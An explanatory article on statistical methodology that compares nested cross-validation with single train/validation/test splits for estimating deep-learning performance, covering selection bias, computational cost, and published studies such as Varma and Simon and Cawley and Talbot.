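# Nested cross-validation and single train/validation/test splits for estimating the performance of deep-learning pipelines

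## How the two protocols work and what they cost

Deep learning means fitting neural networks to example data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Before people rely on a network, they need to know how often it will be wrong on data that played no part in building it. They usually estimate this by dividing the available data once into three parts: one for fitting the network, one for choosing among variants of it, and one for a final test. Nested cross-validation repeats the whole process, including the choice among variants, over several divisions of the same data. It typically takes about 25 times as many training runs. The two protocols also estimate slightly different quantities, which is part of why people disagree about when the extra runs are worthwhile.

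### One classifier, 50 configurations

Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled photographs of leaves and wants a network that tells diseased leaves from healthy ones. Training means adjusting the network's weights in small steps until its outputs on a set of example photographs mostly match the labels. A fit is one complete training run. Nearly all the computation needed to evaluate a network goes into fits, so we measure computation by the number of fits.

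Before training begins, the team has to set the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), the number of layers, and the strength of the penalty on large weights. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) distinguishes hyperparameters, which somebody has to set from outside, from the weights, which the learning algorithm finds from the training data. A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameters. The team has written down 50 configurations and doesn't know which will work best, so it tries them all and keeps the one that does best on photographs left out of training. This search is called tuning, and each of the 50 evaluations is a trial. The pipeline is the whole process that turns the 10,000 photographs into a finished network: rescaling the images, running the trials, choosing the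 best configuration, and fitting the network with it.

### Why the winner's score is too good

Accuracy on the training photographs is almost useless for predicting accuracy on new ones, because a large network can memorise the training set. So the team holds some photographs back and scores the network on those. If the team fixed a single configuration in advance, this score is an unbiased estimate, though it may be high or low by chance. But if the team scores 50 configurations on the same photographs and reports the highest score, that estimate will tend to be too high.

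Each score depends partly on how good the configuration is and partly on chance, including which photographs the team held out and the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices such as its initial weights. *Proper evaluation protocols*, a lecture from Fleuret's deep-learning course, describes training the same classifier 100 times on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing only the random initial weights. The median error was 1.0%, the worst 1.3% and the best 0.82%. If these had been the results of 100 equally good configurations, the best one's error would have been nearly a fifth lower than the median by chance alone.

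Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) describe an extreme case in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, in which a classifier ignores its input and guesses at random between two equally common classes. Its true accuracy is 50% whatever its hyperparameters. Tuning still appears to improve it. The best score rises with the number of trials, and the effect is larger on smaller datasets. If the leaf team tuned 50 such guessers, the best would score about 52.5% on average with 2,000 photographs held back, and about 61% with 100.

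The general argument is short, and Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, give it in a few lines. Write μᵢ for the true average error of configuration i, and mᵢ for its measured error, which is right on average, so that E[mᵢ] = μᵢ. The team reports the smallest m. But the smallest of 50 numbers is never larger than any particular one of them, and so

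$$E[\min(m_1,\dots,m_{50})] \;\le\; \min(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{50}).$$

The right-hand side is the true error of the best possible choice of configuration. The selected configuration's true error cannot be lower than this, but its measured error is on average at least as low, and usually lower. Optimism is the amount by which the selected configuration's score overstates its performance on new data. Tsamardinos and colleagues say that it depends on the number of configurations, how strongly their scores are correlated, the amount of data, and how much better the best configuration is than the rest. It can range from negligible to serious.

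The scores can still be useful for choosing between candidates. As Raschka remarks, if every score is off by the same ten points, the ranking doesn't change. The error becomes a problem when the team reports the winning score as an estimate of performance.

### The single split

The standard remedy is to hold back a second set of photographs. The team shuffles its data and divides it into a training set of 6,000, a validation set of 2,000 and a test set of 2,000. It fits all 50 configurations on the training set, scores each on the validation set and keeps the best. It then refits the winner on the 8,000 training and validation photographs and scores the result once on the test set. The procedure takes 51 fits. Because the test photographs had no part in the choice, any luck that raised the winner's validation score does not raise its test score.

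The test set can serve as a test only once. If the team changes something because of a disappointing test score, the test set has become a validation set. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) applies the same rule to early stopping, the common practice of ending a training run when the score on some held-back data stops improving. Data used to decide when to stop cannot also serve as a test. Early stopping also gives the team a reason to skip the refit, because once the validation photographs have joined the training set, the team has no validation data left for deciding when to stop. Without the refit, the count falls to 50.

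Many teams finish by training the network once more on all 10,000 photographs, because more data usually makes a better network. Raschka points out that this leaves no untouched data, so the network that goes into use has no test score of its own. The team has to assume that this network is at least as good as the one it tested, which was trained on slightly less data.

Fleuret presents a separate validation set as the standard strategy in deep learning and keeps cross-validation for cases where data is scarce.

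### k-fold and flat cross-validation

K-fold cross-validation uses every photograph for scoring, including the majority that a single split leaves out. With k = 5 and one fixed configuration, the team divides the 10,000 photographs into five folds of 2,000, fits the configuration on four of them, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been held out once. The estimate is the average of the five scores and requires five fits. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, give 3, 5 and 10 as the usual values of k. A larger k requires more fits, but a smaller k trains each network on a smaller share of the data, (k − 1)/k, so the average tends to understate the performance that training on the full dataset could produce.

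Tsamardinos and colleagues advise keeping none of the five networks and instead using a sixth, trained on all the data. The five serve only to estimate how well the procedure that produced them works.

With 50 configurations, the obvious extension is to cross-validate each one and take the best. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, found no standard name for this and called it flat cross-validation. It goes as follows:

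```
flat(data, configurations):
    divide data into 5 folds
    for each configuration c:
        for each fold i:
            fit c on the other 4 folds, score it on fold i
        mean_score[c] = average of the 5 scores
    best  = the configuration with the highest mean_score
    model = fit best on all the data
    return model, mean_score[best]
```

Fitting each of the 50 configurations five times and the final model once takes 251 fits. The estimate is again the winning configuration's own score, so it is still optimistic, though chance affects each score less when it is based on 10,000 photographs instead of 2,000. There is also a pessimistic error, because the scores come from networks trained on 8,000 photographs, while the final model is trained on all 10,000 and is probably a little better. Tsamardinos and colleagues say that nobody can know beforehand which error will be larger,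 but that the optimistic one generally is when there is little data and many configurations.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation runs the flat procedure inside a second loop. The outer loop holds back a test fold, and the entire flat procedure uses only the remaining data.

```
nested(data, configurations):
    divide data into 5 outer folds
    for each outer fold o:
        model, unused = flat(data without fold o, configurations)
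        test_score[o] = score model on fold o
    return average of the 5 test scores
```

In the leaf example, the team sets aside 2,000 photographs for testing and divides the other 8,000 into five inner folds of 1,600. It fits each configuration five times, each time on 6,400 photographs, and refits the one with the best average inner score on all 8,000. It then scores that network on the 2,000 test photographs and discards the winning configuration's inner score. The team repeats this for each of the five outer folds, so every photograph serves as test data exactly once.

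The protocol works only if every step that is fitted to data stays inside the loop. If the team computes the average brightness of all 10,000 photographs and uses it to rescale them before the first division, each test fold has already influenced the training data. Baygin and colleagues stress that an outer loop does not correct such a leak. They also insist that related examples stay together. If the team took ten photographs of each plant, all ten belong on the same side of every division, inner and outer, because otherwise the network can raise its score by recognising the individual plant.

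Each outer round tunes from scratch on a different set of 8,000 photographs, so the chosen hyperparameters may differ between rounds. Three rounds might end with a learning rate of 0.001 and two with 0.01, perhaps with different numbers of layers as well. The average is therefore a score for the procedure "try these 50 configurations and keep the best", not for any single configuration. Bischl and colleagues suggest thinking of the pipeline as a "self-tuning" learner that takes in a dataset and outputs a network, choosing its own hyperparameters much as ordinary training finds weights. Nested cross-validation is then plain cross-validation of that learner, and the five winning configurations are temporary by-products, like the weights of the five discarded networks.

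The team still needs a network to use, so it runs the tuning one last time on all 10,000 photographs. This is exactly the flat procedure and takes 251 more fits. Wainer and Cawley conclude that a team deploys the same configuration whether it evaluated by the flat procedure or the nested one. For a team with one pipeline, the extra computing gives a less biased estimate of performance but doesn't change the network.

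*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) notes that nesting does not estimate the error of the final network itself, which makes the result harder to interpret. It also notes that nesting is usually impractical for people who tune by hand, since they would have to repeat the same informal search in every outer round and may not remember what they tried. In practice, the tuning has to be automated before it can be nested.

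### What the scores are estimates of

Two properties describe how good an estimate is. Let R̂ be the error that a protocol yields and R the true error it is meant to match. Then

$$\text{Bias} = E[\hat R] - R, \qquad \text{Variance} = E\big[(\hat R - E[\hat R])^2\big],$$

where E stands for the average over many imagined repetitions, each with a fresh dataset and a fresh division of it. Bias is a steady lean and variance is scatter. For an error rate, optimism is a negative bias, while training on less data than the final network will have gives a positive one.

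With a single split, as Bischl and colleagues describe, a large test set leaves too little data for training, and a small one makes the score erratic. If the leaf network's true error is 10%, the measured error will typically differ from it by about 0.7 percentage points on a random test set of 2,000 photographs and by about 2.1 points on one of 200. Averaging over folds reduces the problem because every photograph contributes to the score and each network still trains on most of the data.

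There is some ambiguity about R. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish two true errors. Let D be the dataset, f_D the network that the pipeline makes from it, (x, y) a new example, and ℓ a loss that is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The first is model error, the error rate of one particular trained network on new data:

$$\mathrm{Err}_D = E\big[\ell(f_D(x), y) \mid D\big].$$

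The second is pipeline error, the average of this over all the datasets of the same size that the team might have collected:

$$\mathrm{Err} = E\big[\mathrm{Err}_D\big].$$

Bates and colleagues write that model error is of most interest to "a practitioner deploying a specific model", while pipeline error may matter more to a researcher comparing methods. For example, a farm that installs the leaf classifier wants to know how accurate its own copy is, but a researcher proposing a new way to train leaf classifiers wants to know how accurate the results will be when other people use the method with other photographs.

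The test score from a single split is an unbiased estimate of model error if the team deploys the same network it tested. Cross-validated scores, including nested ones, average over several networks that won't be deployed, so they make more sense as estimates of pipeline error at a slightly smaller dataset size. Bates and colleagues proved for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates pipeline error more closely than it estimates the error of the model fitted to the data at hand. They found the same for a single split followed by a refit on all the data. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but it is a reason not to treat either protocol's score as a guarantee of how a network refitted at the end will perform.

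The same paper is also the source of a confusion over names, because Bates and colleagues use "nested cross-validation" for a different procedure of their own. It also has an inner and an outer loop, but it involves no tuning and instead builds a confidence interval around the estimated error of one fixed configuration. This second use continues in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (Cao and Stringer, 2026), which adopts it throughout and puts the number of fits at 3,000 for one configuration, with five folds and the 200 repetitions that Bates and colleagues suggest. Computing such an interval for each of 50 configurations would take 50 times as many fits. Readers can tell which procedure a paper means by checking whether the inner loop is used to choose between configurations.

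### Counting the fits

According to Baygin and colleagues, nested cross-validation with T configurations, K outer folds and J inner folds requires K(J·T + 1) fits. With T = 50 and five folds at both levels, this is 5 × (5 × 50 + 1) = 1,255 fits. A variant keeps the five outer folds but tunes on a single validation set inside each. This is the same as running the single split five times with a different test fold each time, and requires 5 × (50 + 1) = 255 fits. The times below assume one machine doing one fit after another.

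| Protocol | Fits for T = 50 | One minute per fit | One hour per fit | One week per fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split, one refit | 50 + 1 = 51 | 51 minutes | 2.1 days | just under 1 year |
| Flat 5-fold | 5 × 50 + 1 = 251 | 4.2 hours | 10.5 days | 4.8 years |
| Five outer folds, one validation split in each | 5 × (50 + 1) = 255 | 4.3 hours | 10.6 days | 4.9 years |
| Nested 5-by-5 | 5 × (5 × 50 + 1) = 1,255 | 20.9 hours | 52 days | 24 years |

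The flat total includes the network to be deployed, but the totals for the two protocols with an outer loop omit it. The nested total becomes 1,506 if the team finishes by tuning on all its data. Published formulas differ on such details. Tsamardinos and colleagues arrive at 1,256 fits for the same 50 configurations and five outer folds. This is close to the 1,255 above only by coincidence, because they use four inner folds instead of five and include the final round of tuning.

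The number of fits is also only an approximate measure of computation, because fits on more photographs take longer. If every run makes the same number of passes over its training photographs, a fit on 8,000 takes a third longer than a fit on 6,000. After adjusting for this, nested cross-validation takes the leaf team about 26 times as much computation as the single split. Flat cross-validation takes 6.5 times as much, and the five outer folds with one validation split in each take exactly 5 times as much.

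Adding machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time. With 50 machines and week-long fits, the single split takes two weeks, one for the trials and one for the refit. The nested version takes 26 weeks and still uses 24 machine-years. Fifty configurations is also a small search. Five hyperparameters with four candidate values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and Baygin and colleagues calculate that trying them all with ten outer and five inner folds takes 51,210 fits. That is about five weeks of computing at a minute per fit, or nearly six years at an hour per fit.

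## The case for a single fixed split

Defenders of a single split rarely argue that it is the better statistical method. According to *Cross Validation and Classification*, a set of machine-learning lecture notes, k-fold cross-validation is always statistically better, and anyone with enough computing power should prefer it. But it takes several times as many fits, and defenders of the single split reply that these often need more computing power than is available and would add little when test data is plentiful. They also have two arguments that don't depend on computing power. Laboratories can compare results more easily if they all use the same split, and a team that will deploy one network needs to know how well that particular network performs.

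### What a fit costs

Technica Curiosa's *Image Classification, Section 2*, a repost of notes from a Stanford course on image recognition, gives the expense of cross-validation as the reason people prefer a single validation split. That expense depends heavily on how long each fit takes. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a high-end AI chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. If each of the leaf team's fits took an hour on one such chip, the single split would cost roughly $75 to $150 and the 5-by-5 nested procedure $1,900 to $3,800, which many university groups could afford. If each fit took a week, the single split would cost $13,000 to $26,000 and the nested procedure $316,000 to $633,000, which most of them could not.

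Nested cross-validation is too expensive for the largest models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI spent $490 million training its 2025 language model Grok 4, using about 246 million hours of computing on H100 chips. The estimate is based on what is known about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI scaled up. Training such a model five times, once for each outer fold, would cost nearly $2.5 billion before any tuning. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in 2024 that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years.

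AI companies experiment first and then commit to one large training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about $500 million of it, or 10%, went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to things like experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models.

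These figures support the cost argument for final runs but weaken it for everything else. Repeating each final run five times would have added $2 billion to OpenAI's bill without improving its product. But a company that spends most of its budget on experiments, which it uses to decide which methods work, could afford to repeat some of the small ones.

Even researchers who want more repetition accept that full repetition takes too much computation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) say that strong evidence for one algorithm over another ideally requires many trials of the whole pipeline, with different data samples, initial weights and hyperparameters. They call this "prohibitively expensive" and say that researchers cut corners as a result.

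### How precise one test score can be

A team that can train only one final network can still measure that network's accuracy closely, because scoring a photograph takes far less computing than training on it. On the forum of fast.ai, a deep-learning course, a student asked, "Why isn't cross-validation used in training?" The first answer was "Generally there's enough data that validation uncertainty isn't a major issue." The student replied that some datasets aren't so big.

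A standard formula shows how much data is enough. Suppose a finished network classifies a random new example correctly with probability p, and the team tests it on n independent examples. Each example adds 1 or 0 to the number of correct answers, with variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent examples add up, so the number of correct answers has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the binomial standard error:

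$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. For a network with 80% accuracy, the standard error on n test examples is 0.4/√n, so the 95% margin is ±7.8 percentage points with 100 examples, ±2.5 with 1,000 and ±0.35 with 50,000. Halving the margin requires four times as many examples.

The formula assumes that the test examples are independent. If the leaf team's 2,000 test photographs show 200 plants, ten photographs each, and the network tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the test set contains little more information than 200 photographs of different plants would. If the network always gets all ten right or all ten wrong, the margin is 5.5 points instead of 1.8.

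The formula also treats the network as fixed. If the team retrained with a new seed, repeated the tuning or collected a different 10,000 photographs, it would get a different network with a different true accuracy. Write a for the true accuracy of the network that one run of the pipeline produces. Over many fresh runs, each with its own data, the variance of the test score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{E[a(1-a)]}{n} + \mathrm{Var}(a).$$

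A larger test set shrinks the first term but does not affect the second. The table shows the result for a pipeline with an average accuracy of 80%, assuming for illustration that true accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

| Test examples | 95% margin for the network tested | 95% margin for the pipeline's average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points | 8.1 points |
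| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 50,000 | 0.35 points | 2.0 points |

With 100 test examples, the margin of error is about the same for the trained network as for the pipeline, because most of the error comes from the small test set. With 50,000, the score is nearly exact for the network tested but can easily be two points off for the pipeline, because results vary between training runs. A team can measure that variation only by training more than once. It exists even on easy tasks, as the spread among Fleuret's 100 digit classifiers showed.

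### Comparing results between laboratories

If all laboratories train and test on the same examples, they can compare their published results directly. Suppose 20 laboratories each invent a method. With a shared split, 20 evaluations are enough to rank the methods. If each laboratory used a private split, it would also have to retrain and test the other 19 methods to make a fair comparison, for a total of 400 evaluations.

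Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) write in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* that when a paper doesn't use an open dataset or doesn't say how it divided the data, an independent team has to spend substantial time and computation finding data and splits that give comparable results.

A shared test set also makes the comparison more precise. Say one network scores 82% and another 80%, each on its own 1,000 examples. The difference of 2 points has a margin of 3.4 points, so it could easily be chance. If both networks take the same test, an unusually hard set of examples lowers both scores and much of the luck cancels. Let b be the share of examples that only the better network gets right, and c the share that only the other one does. The standard error of the difference is then

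$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With b = 4% and c = 2%, the margin falls to 1.5 points, so the same 2-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

This is a good argument for a public division of the data, but the division doesn't have to be a single split. A dataset's publishers could release five folds instead, and laboratories that used them could compare their averages just as directly, though they would need five times as many final fits. With a single split, a method may win partly because it happens to suit that split, and this affects every laboratory that uses it. Repeated use of a public test set may also gradually make its scores less trustworthy.

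### When one network goes into use

Cross-validation can mislead someone who already has a network. Suppose the leaf pipeline produces networks that are 85% accurate on average, but the farm's copy came from a bad run and is only 82% accurate. Nested cross-validation would give an estimate near 85%, whereas testing the farm's own copy on a large test set would give one near 82%, which is the accuracy the farm will get. In Bates and colleagues' terms, the farm wants to know model error rather than pipeline error. The same is true of anyone using Grok 4, since xAI is unlikely to retrain it from scratch on a different sample of data.

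The argument for a single fixed split is weaker for teams that refit on all their data before release, because the network they deploy is not the one they tested.

Researchers who propose a new training method usually make claims about pipeline error, but a single split measures the error of individual networks. This somewhat weakens the argument from comparability, since benchmark tables mostly exist to compare methods. A difference of half a point on 50,000 test examples may be good evidence that one laboratory's network is better than another's, but weak evidence that its training method is better.

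### What researchers do

For *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) asked authors at these two leading machine-learning conferences how they ran their experiments. About 36% of the NeurIPS authors and 49% of the ICLR authors replied. The great majority of those with experiments tuned their hyperparameters, almost half of them by hand. Most of the others used grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values. They typically tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 fits. A grid within that budget is coarse, with room for only three values each of three hyperparameters (27 fits) or two values each of five (32 fits).

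The surveyed authors typically reported four results per model on each task to indicate the variation, and about half of them used a different seed for each result. Bouthillier and Varoquaux think the high cost of fitting modern models is the most likely reason for such small numbers. They warn that too little tuning biases the results and too few repetitions limit statistical power. Their survey is now about seven years old. If hand tuning is still as common, many research teams couldn't nest their tuning even if they had the money.

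For fields with large public benchmarks, the best evidence of how researchers divide their data is an audit by Coakley and colleagues, who used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers that used an open dataset rose from 68% to 91%, so more papers could now use a shared split. The audit also recorded whether each paper specified its split, but it counted percentages, predefined splits and cross-validation alike, so we can't tell from it how common the single split is. Among 325 empirical papers from 2013 to 2016 that researchers had classified by hand, only 126 specified their split. In the larger audit, the share that did so rose by about 2 percentage points a year until 2018 and by less than half a point a year after that.

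More direct counts exist for specialised fields, where researchers often collect their own smaller datasets. Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, reviewed 47 studies, of which 32 used training, validation and test sets, 7 used cross-validation instead, and 8 divided their data inadequately or didn't explain how they did it. By contrast, Long, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Software Bug Reports*, reviewed 204 studies that applied machine learning to bug reports and found that cross-validation, usually with ten folds, was the most common procedure, at 47.5%. They add that cross-validation may become impractical as deep learning spreads, because it requires repeated training.

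Both reviews mix neural networks with methods that take much less computation to fit, so they can't show how often deep-learning researchers cross-validate. Neither counts nested cross-validation separately. The contrast between them suggests that habits within a field, as well as the amount of data, influence the choice of protocol. One study that Cao and colleagues reviewed had 4,124 Facebook posts from 43 students and another had 56 million tweets from 70,000 people, yet a single split was the usual choice across the group.

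Cao and colleagues also found that only 13 of the 47 studies tuned all their models. Another 4 tuned some of them, and the other 30 either kept fixed settings or reported no tuning. A study that does no tuning doesn't need the inner loop of nested cross-validation. Comparisons may also be unfair if researchers tune one model and leave the others on default settings, as happened in one study Cao and colleagues describe.

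### When a single split is enough

The case for a single split is strong when the test set is large, resembles the data the network will process in deployment, and is rarely consulted.

The size of the test set depends on the margin of error the team can tolerate. At 80% accuracy, the standard error formula gives about 6,100 test examples for a margin of one point and about 24,600 for half a point. A team with a million photographs can easily set aside that many, but the leaf team has only 10,000 and would have to give up most of them for a one-point margin. Some estimates also rely on only a small part of the test set. If 5% of the 2,000 test photographs show diseased leaves, the team has 100 examples from which to estimate how often the network detects disease. At a detection rate of 80%, the margin is back to 7.8 points.

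A larger test set doesn't help if its examples don't represent the data the network will be used on. A network trained on one farm's photographs may do worse at another farm, and 50,000 more test photographs from the first farm would only make the estimate for that farm more precise. A fixed split has an advantage here because the team can deliberately choose which examples to test on. Some of the bug-report studies trained on older reports and tested on newer ones, which Long and colleagues consider more realistic for data that changes over time. K-fold cross-validation with random folds would let the model learn from reports written after the ones it has to classify.

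The margin is also valid only if the test examples had no influence on the network. Tuning on the test set breaks this condition, but the formula does not account for tuning, so the margin for 50,000 examples is still 0.35 points however many times a team has used the test set.

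## The case for repeating the tuning inside an outer loop

Tuning, like fitting weights, can exploit chance patterns in the data, so a fair test needs examples that have influenced neither. A single split provides such examples, but only a few if the dataset is small. Supporters of nested cross-validation want every example to be used for testing. Each test fold must then be kept out of both tuning and training, so the tuning has to be repeated for every fold.

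### Choice and assessment

The idea is older than deep learning. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, distinguished using cross-validation to choose a prediction rule from using it to assess how well the chosen rule works.

Stone worked with the extreme form of cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time. Write D∖i for the dataset without example i, and ĉ(D) for the configuration that cross-validation on D selects. Let f with subscripts c and D be the model that configuration c produces from D, and ℓ the loss, as before. The flat score of the winning configuration is then

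$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{\hat c(D),\,D\setminus i}(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

and Stone's assessment is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{\hat c(D\setminus i),\,D\setminus i}(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

In both formulas, the model that predicts example i is fitted without it. In the flat score, example i still helps to select the configuration, because ĉ(D) depends on the whole dataset. Stone's version selects the configuration again without example i, leaving out each remaining example j in turn, so Stone called the analysis "two-deep". With 40 examples, this takes 40 × 39 = 1,560 fits per configuration. Even for fitting a straight line, Stone found the resulting formula "hopelessly complex" and left the calculation to a computer.

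Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, point out that this is the procedure now called nested cross-validation. They also warn that some authors call it "double cross-validation", although Stone used "double-cross" for a two-stage way of choosing a model.

### Tuning on pure noise

In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) measured how much the difference matters when data is scarce. They were concerned with medical studies that record the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. They generated at least 1,000 artificial datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 gene measurements per sample. The measurements were unrelated to the classes, so every classifier had a true error of 50%, which they confirmed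 on 20,000 fresh samples.

They tuned two kinds of classifier by flat cross-validation. The first assigns a sample to the class whose average gene profile it most resembles, and its only hyperparameter controls how many genes it uses. Its lowest cross-validation error averaged 37.8% and fell below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets. A researcher with one of those datasets could have reported a genetic test that was over 70% accurate when it was actually no better than chance. The second classifier was a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a boundary as far as possible from the samples on either side. Its lowest error averaged 41.7%.

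Nested cross-validation of the gene-profile classifier gave an average error of 54.2%. Varma and Simon attribute the 4 points above chance to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but more data can't help when there is nothing to learn. A more likely cause is that removing one sample leaves 19 of its class against 20 of the other, so a classifier that favours the larger class will tend to get the removed sample wrong. In a further simulation, they made 10 of the 6,000 genes informative. The nested estimate for the support vector machine was again somewhat pessimistic, at 35.3% against a true error of 32.0%.

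Varma and Simon also calculate that comparing even a few configurations can produce this optimism. If five configurations are equally good, and their measured errors are independent and as likely to be too low as too high, the lowest measured error will be too low 97% of the time. In practice the errors are correlated, so the chance is somewhat smaller.

Forty samples with 6,000 measurements each is close to a worst case. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* (2014), a study of models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure, notes that the bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. Varma and Simon also accept that a large set of independent examples would solve the problem without nesting, and they aim their argument at people who can't set one aside.

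### How a search overfits

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that noisy validation scores inflate the selected model's estimated performance, and can also make the tuned model worse and change which method seems best.

In one experiment, a classifier was tuned separately on each of 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples, with its hyperparameters adjusted step by step to lower the four-fold cross-validation error. The cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the hyperparameters began to fit peculiarities of the 64 examples. Ending the search on a configuration that does worse on new data than an earlier one is called overtuning.

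Even if the validation score is right on average, its variance can cause a different configuration to score best each time the team draws a new validation set. When Cawley and Talbot increased their validation sets from 64 examples to 256, the selected hyperparameters clustered more tightly around the best values.

A search with more hyperparameters has more ways to fit the noise. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the same classifier on 13 benchmark datasets, a simple one with a single scaling hyperparameter for all the input features and a flexible one with a separate hyperparameter for each feature. Setting the flexible version's hyperparameters all equal gives the simple version, so with perfect tuning the flexible version could never do worse. Yet the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the benchmarks, and the flexible version on only one. On a heart-disease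 dataset with 13 features and 170 training examples, the flexible version had the better cross-validation score, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

A popular shortcut shows how this can change the ranking of methods. Most of the 13 benchmarks come with 100 ready-made splits. To save time, many researchers tuned on only the first five, then used the median value of each hyperparameter on all 100. Cawley and Talbot compared this shortcut with tuning separately on every split. The table gives the error rates of three related classifiers on the heart-disease data.

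| Classifier | Tuned afresh on every split | Medians from five splits |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 16.67% | 16.40% |
| Kernel ridge regression | 16.73% | 15.72% |
| Kernel logistic regression | 16.81% | 16.12% |

With the shortcut, the Gaussian process drops from first place to last. The differences in the middle column are far too small to be meaningful, and the three classifiers were practically tied across all 13 benchmarks, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. But when Cawley and Talbot used the shortcut for kernel ridge regression alone, its average rank improved to 1.23 and it appeared significantly better than the other two.

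Leakage causes part of this bias, because some training examples from the first five splits are test examples in the others. But the bias persisted in a simulation with no such overlap. The median of five searches is usually a better choice than the result of any one of them, and somebody with a single dataset gets only one search. The shortcut therefore helps most where a method's own tuning is least reliable, which hides how unreliable that tuning is.

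Cawley and Talbot also measured the effect of tuning once on all the data, as researchers often do in a preliminary study, and then cross-validating with the hyperparameters fixed. On all 13 benchmarks, this gave a lower error estimate than tuning inside each fold. The median difference was 0.2 percentage points and the largest was 1.2. Competing methods in the same study often differed by no more than 0.2 points, though a doctor would hardly notice a difference that small. Wainer and Cawley later argued that nested cross-validation is excessive for most practical choices between classifiers.

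Results from one benchmark support testing on more than one split. The classifier that was slightly better on average won on 64 of 100 random splits and lost on 36. A researcher with only one split would have had more than a one-in-three chance of preferring the classifier that was worse on average.

### Nested cross-validation of deep networks

Cawley and Talbot were able to run all their experiments on a single workstation because their classifiers are quick to fit. *Integration of nested cross-validation, automated hyperparameter optimization, high-performance computing* (Calle, Bates and colleagues, 2025) describes NACHOS, software that applies nested cross-validation to deep networks for medical images and spreads the fits over many processors.

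NACHOS runs the nested procedure as three loops. The first goes over k test folds, the second over n configurations, and the third over the other k − 1 folds, using each in turn as the validation set for a network trained on the remaining k − 2. This takes k(k − 1)n tuning fits, plus k refits.

Half of the tuning fits look avoidable. NACHOS uses the same folds at both levels, so it trains each configuration twice on the same data, for example once with fold 1 for testing and fold 2 for validation, and once with the two swapped. One network could serve both cases, unless the validation fold is also used for early stopping.

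Calle and colleagues drew nine configurations at random from 648 possible combinations. Each specified one of three standard image-recognition architectures, the learning rate and how fast it decays, the number of images per weight update, and two settings for momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. They used the same nine configurations for both datasets.

| | Chest X-rays | Kidney scans |
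|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell enlarged hearts from normal X-rays | Tell three kinds of kidney tissue apart |
| Images | 4,960 | 18,000 |
| Folds | 4, one for each public collection | 10, one for each kidney |
| Tuning fits and refits | 108 + 4 | 810 + 10 |
| Accuracy on individual folds | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 |
| Standard deviation between folds | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Average accuracy | 0.75 | 0.84 |
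| Standard error of the average | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The kidney scans are a good reason not to rely on a single split. If Calle and colleagues had held out just one kidney, they could have reported an accuracy anywhere from 71% to 96%, depending on the kidney. The binomial formula would have missed most of this variation. For 1,800 test images and an accuracy of 84%, it gives a margin of only 1.7 points, because it treats images of the same kidney as independent. The dataset's 18,000 images come from only ten kidneys, which limits how precisely they can be used to estimate a network's accuracy on a new kidney.

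The standard error of 0.03 describes the uncertainty of the average accuracy. Calle and colleagues mistakenly interpret it as meaning that accuracy on new kidneys will vary by roughly 3 points around the average, but accuracy on individual kidneys varied with a standard deviation of 9 points. The standard error probably also understates the uncertainty of the average, because the fold scores are correlated. *Validating the validation* (2020) cites simulations in which such standard errors considerably understated the actual error.

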